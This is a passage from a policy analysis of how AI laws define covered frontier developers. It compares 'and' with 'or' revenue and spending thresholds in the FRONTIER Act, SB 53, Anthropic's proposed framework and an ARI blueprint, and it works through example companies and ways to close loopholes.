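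The difference matters most for avoidance. A developer escapes an "and" test by getting under whichever line is cheaper to duck, and an "or" test only by getting under both. If getting under the revenue line costs *a* and getting under the research line costs *b*, then

Cost of escaping "revenue and research" = the smaller of *a* and *b*

Cost of escaping "revenue or research" = *a* + *b*

The developer with $700 million of revenue and $1.5 billion of research spending could move most of its revenue to a partner through a new reseller contract, which might cost $1 million in legal fees. Splitting its research between two independent laboratories would waste about $150 million a year. It could avoid an "and" test for $1 million, while avoiding an "or" test would cost $151 million in the first year. Adding a second metric with "and" therefore never makes a law harder to avoid, and makes it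 easier to avoid if the new metric is easy to manipulate.

Coverage is also harder to prove under an "and" test, because the government has to establish two figures and a developer can defeat the case by casting doubt on one. Under an "or" test, the government can rely on whichever figure has better records.

Suppose that a regulator using public information correctly judges whether a company exceeds a threshold 90% of the time, and that its errors on the two metrics are independent. For a developer over both thresholds, an "and" test gives the right answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and an "or" test 99% of the time. For a developer under both, the "or" test wrongly includes it 19% of the time, against 1% for the "and" test. Real errors tend to occur together, since a secretive company hides information relevant to both metrics, so the true gaps would be smaller. The "or" test would still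 miss fewer large developers and wrongly include more small ones.

Which error is worse depends on the duties. A company that publishes a safety framework it didn't owe has lost some staff time, and it can show the regulator its accounts to prove that it was below the thresholds. A developer that is wrongly left out may never come to the regulator's attention again. That favours combining the metrics with "or" for disclosure duties. The case for "and" gets stronger as the duties get heavier.

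An "and" in an exemption becomes an "or" in the test for losing it. The European definition of a small or medium-sized company requires fewer than 250 staff and a figure under one of two financial limits. A company therefore loses its exemption if it has 250 or more staff, or if it exceeds both financial limits. The staff limit is hard to get around, but the financial test is easy because staying under either limit is enough. That is how the laboratory with €1 billion in the bank and no sales kept its status.

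### The FRONTIER Act's tiers against Anthropic's test

Both upper tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives text require a developer to meet a revenue threshold and an AI spending threshold over 36 months. The thresholds are $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending for the "large" tier, and $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending for the "very large" tier.

A developer meets the size test in Anthropic's June framework if, in one year, it has $500 million in AI revenue or spends $1 billion on AI research. Baker Botts reports that the company has since given members of Congress a private draft bill based on that framework. Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington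 to stop a model.

Whether Anthropic's test is the stricter one depends as much on the amounts and periods as on its use of "or". This comparison assumes four frontier developers whose figures stay the same for three years.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER "large" | FRONTIER "very large" | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with nothing to sell | 0 | $4 billion | No | No | No | Yes |
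| Mid-sized laboratory | $100 million, all from AI | $400 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lean seller of AI | $800 million, all from AI | $200 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Retailer that trained one model | $20 billion, none from AI | $50 million | Yes | No | No | No |

Neither the federal bill's test nor Anthropic's is stricter for every company. The mid-sized laboratory has spent $1.2 billion over the 36 months, so the federal bill covers it, even though its yearly figures are far below both of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's test covers the lean seller, but the federal bill does not, because the company has spent only $600 million in three years.

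The laboratory with nothing to sell is the most worrying of the four. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but calls its top tier a loophole because a venture still doing research could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. He would place a developer in the "very large" tier if it met either the revenue or the spending threshold.

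King's change helps, but it leaves a gap for laboratories that have spent less than $10 billion. A laboratory spending $4 billion a year passes $1 billion in total after three months and $10 billion after two and a half years. In the 27 months between, it would owe only the basic duties, because the "large" tier would still have its revenue floor. Safe Superintelligence, the one real company that people usually cite for this problem, would stay outside both tiers because its reported $3 billion of funding is less than a third of the $10 billion line.

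His change would also bring in companies that the tier was not meant for. The bill counts all revenue, so the retailer in the table, with $60 billion over 36 months, would become a very large frontier developer because of one model. It would have to hire a licensed verification organisation which, according to King, would examine its operations and report on them every six months. Anthropic's version avoids this by counting only revenue from AI, but this leads to the arguments over subscriptions and advertising.

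The same swap would work even worse in the "large" tier. If $50 million of revenue over three years were enough, any frontier developer with a modest paying business would count as large, and the $1 billion spending threshold would hardly matter. An "or" test needs higher thresholds than an "and" test to cover a similar group.

A simpler repair is to delete the revenue floor. Its only effect is to exclude developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and taken in $50 million or less. The spending threshold already excludes start-ups that can't afford a safety framework. The developers excluded by the floor are laboratories that rely on investors' money and developers that give their models away. The drafters may have wanted to exempt the second kind, but the bill's sponsors have not said so.

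ARI's blueprint has a $100 million spending threshold and a model threshold of 10^26 operations, but no revenue floor. The two thresholds overlap heavily because a run of that size costs $120 million to $562 million under Denain and Wu's main assumptions, so a developer that has just finished one will nearly always pass the spending test too.

The spending threshold mostly ends coverage for developers that have stopped training, and may delay it for those that have barely started. The blueprint says it covers only "a handful of well-resourced" developers, but the operations threshold is currently what keeps that number small. The $100 million spending threshold will start to limit it too when 10^26 operations cost much less. The group's letter to the White House added $500 million of AI revenue as an alternative, which would keep covering a developer that sells a frontier model but has cut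 back on training.

#### Applying the tiers to the ten

The commentary's estimate of roughly five companies in the top tier fits the table. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and xAI (counted with SpaceX) clearly have enough money to qualify. A company can reach the top tier quickly. Anthropic's combined revenue for 2024 and 2025 was about $5 billion, almost exactly the top-tier threshold, and six months later the total was about $21 billion.

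MiniMax is the closest example of a smaller company that the "large" tier might cover. Its revenue rose from $30.5 million in 2024 to $79 million in 2025, which is above the $50 million floor. It spent $189 million on research in 2024 and $253 million in 2025. It would have to spend another $558 million in 2026, more than double its 2025 spending, to bring its three-year total to $1 billion. It would also need a frontier model. Mistral is well above the revenue floor, but there is no public figure for its spending.

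### From $500 million in June to two lines in July

The sponsors' June draft defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time. It would have covered the same five companies in the table. Replacing that threshold affected developers that spend heavily but have less than $500 million in revenue, and those that have high revenue but spend little on AI.

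The sponsors have given no direct reason for the switch. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, does not mention the old figure. In the announcement, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, comes closest to an explanation when he says that tying coverage to large investments in AI research lets smaller companies avoid needless paperwork. Scott Peters, another co-sponsor, credits researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft but does not say which changes they asked for.

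Franklin's reason adequately explains the spending threshold, but not why the sponsors also kept a revenue threshold, since the spending threshold would already exclude a company with little money to spend.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* treats the change as a fix for the problem of laboratories with capital but no revenue, which its author had complained about two days earlier. That complaint is unlikely to have prompted the change, because the bill's text is dated 22 July, the day before its introduction. Others may have raised the same point sooner.

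Broadband Breakfast and Lau et al. report no change to these numbers in Representative Trahan's November revision. If she drops the revenue floor, one line will be deleted from the text.
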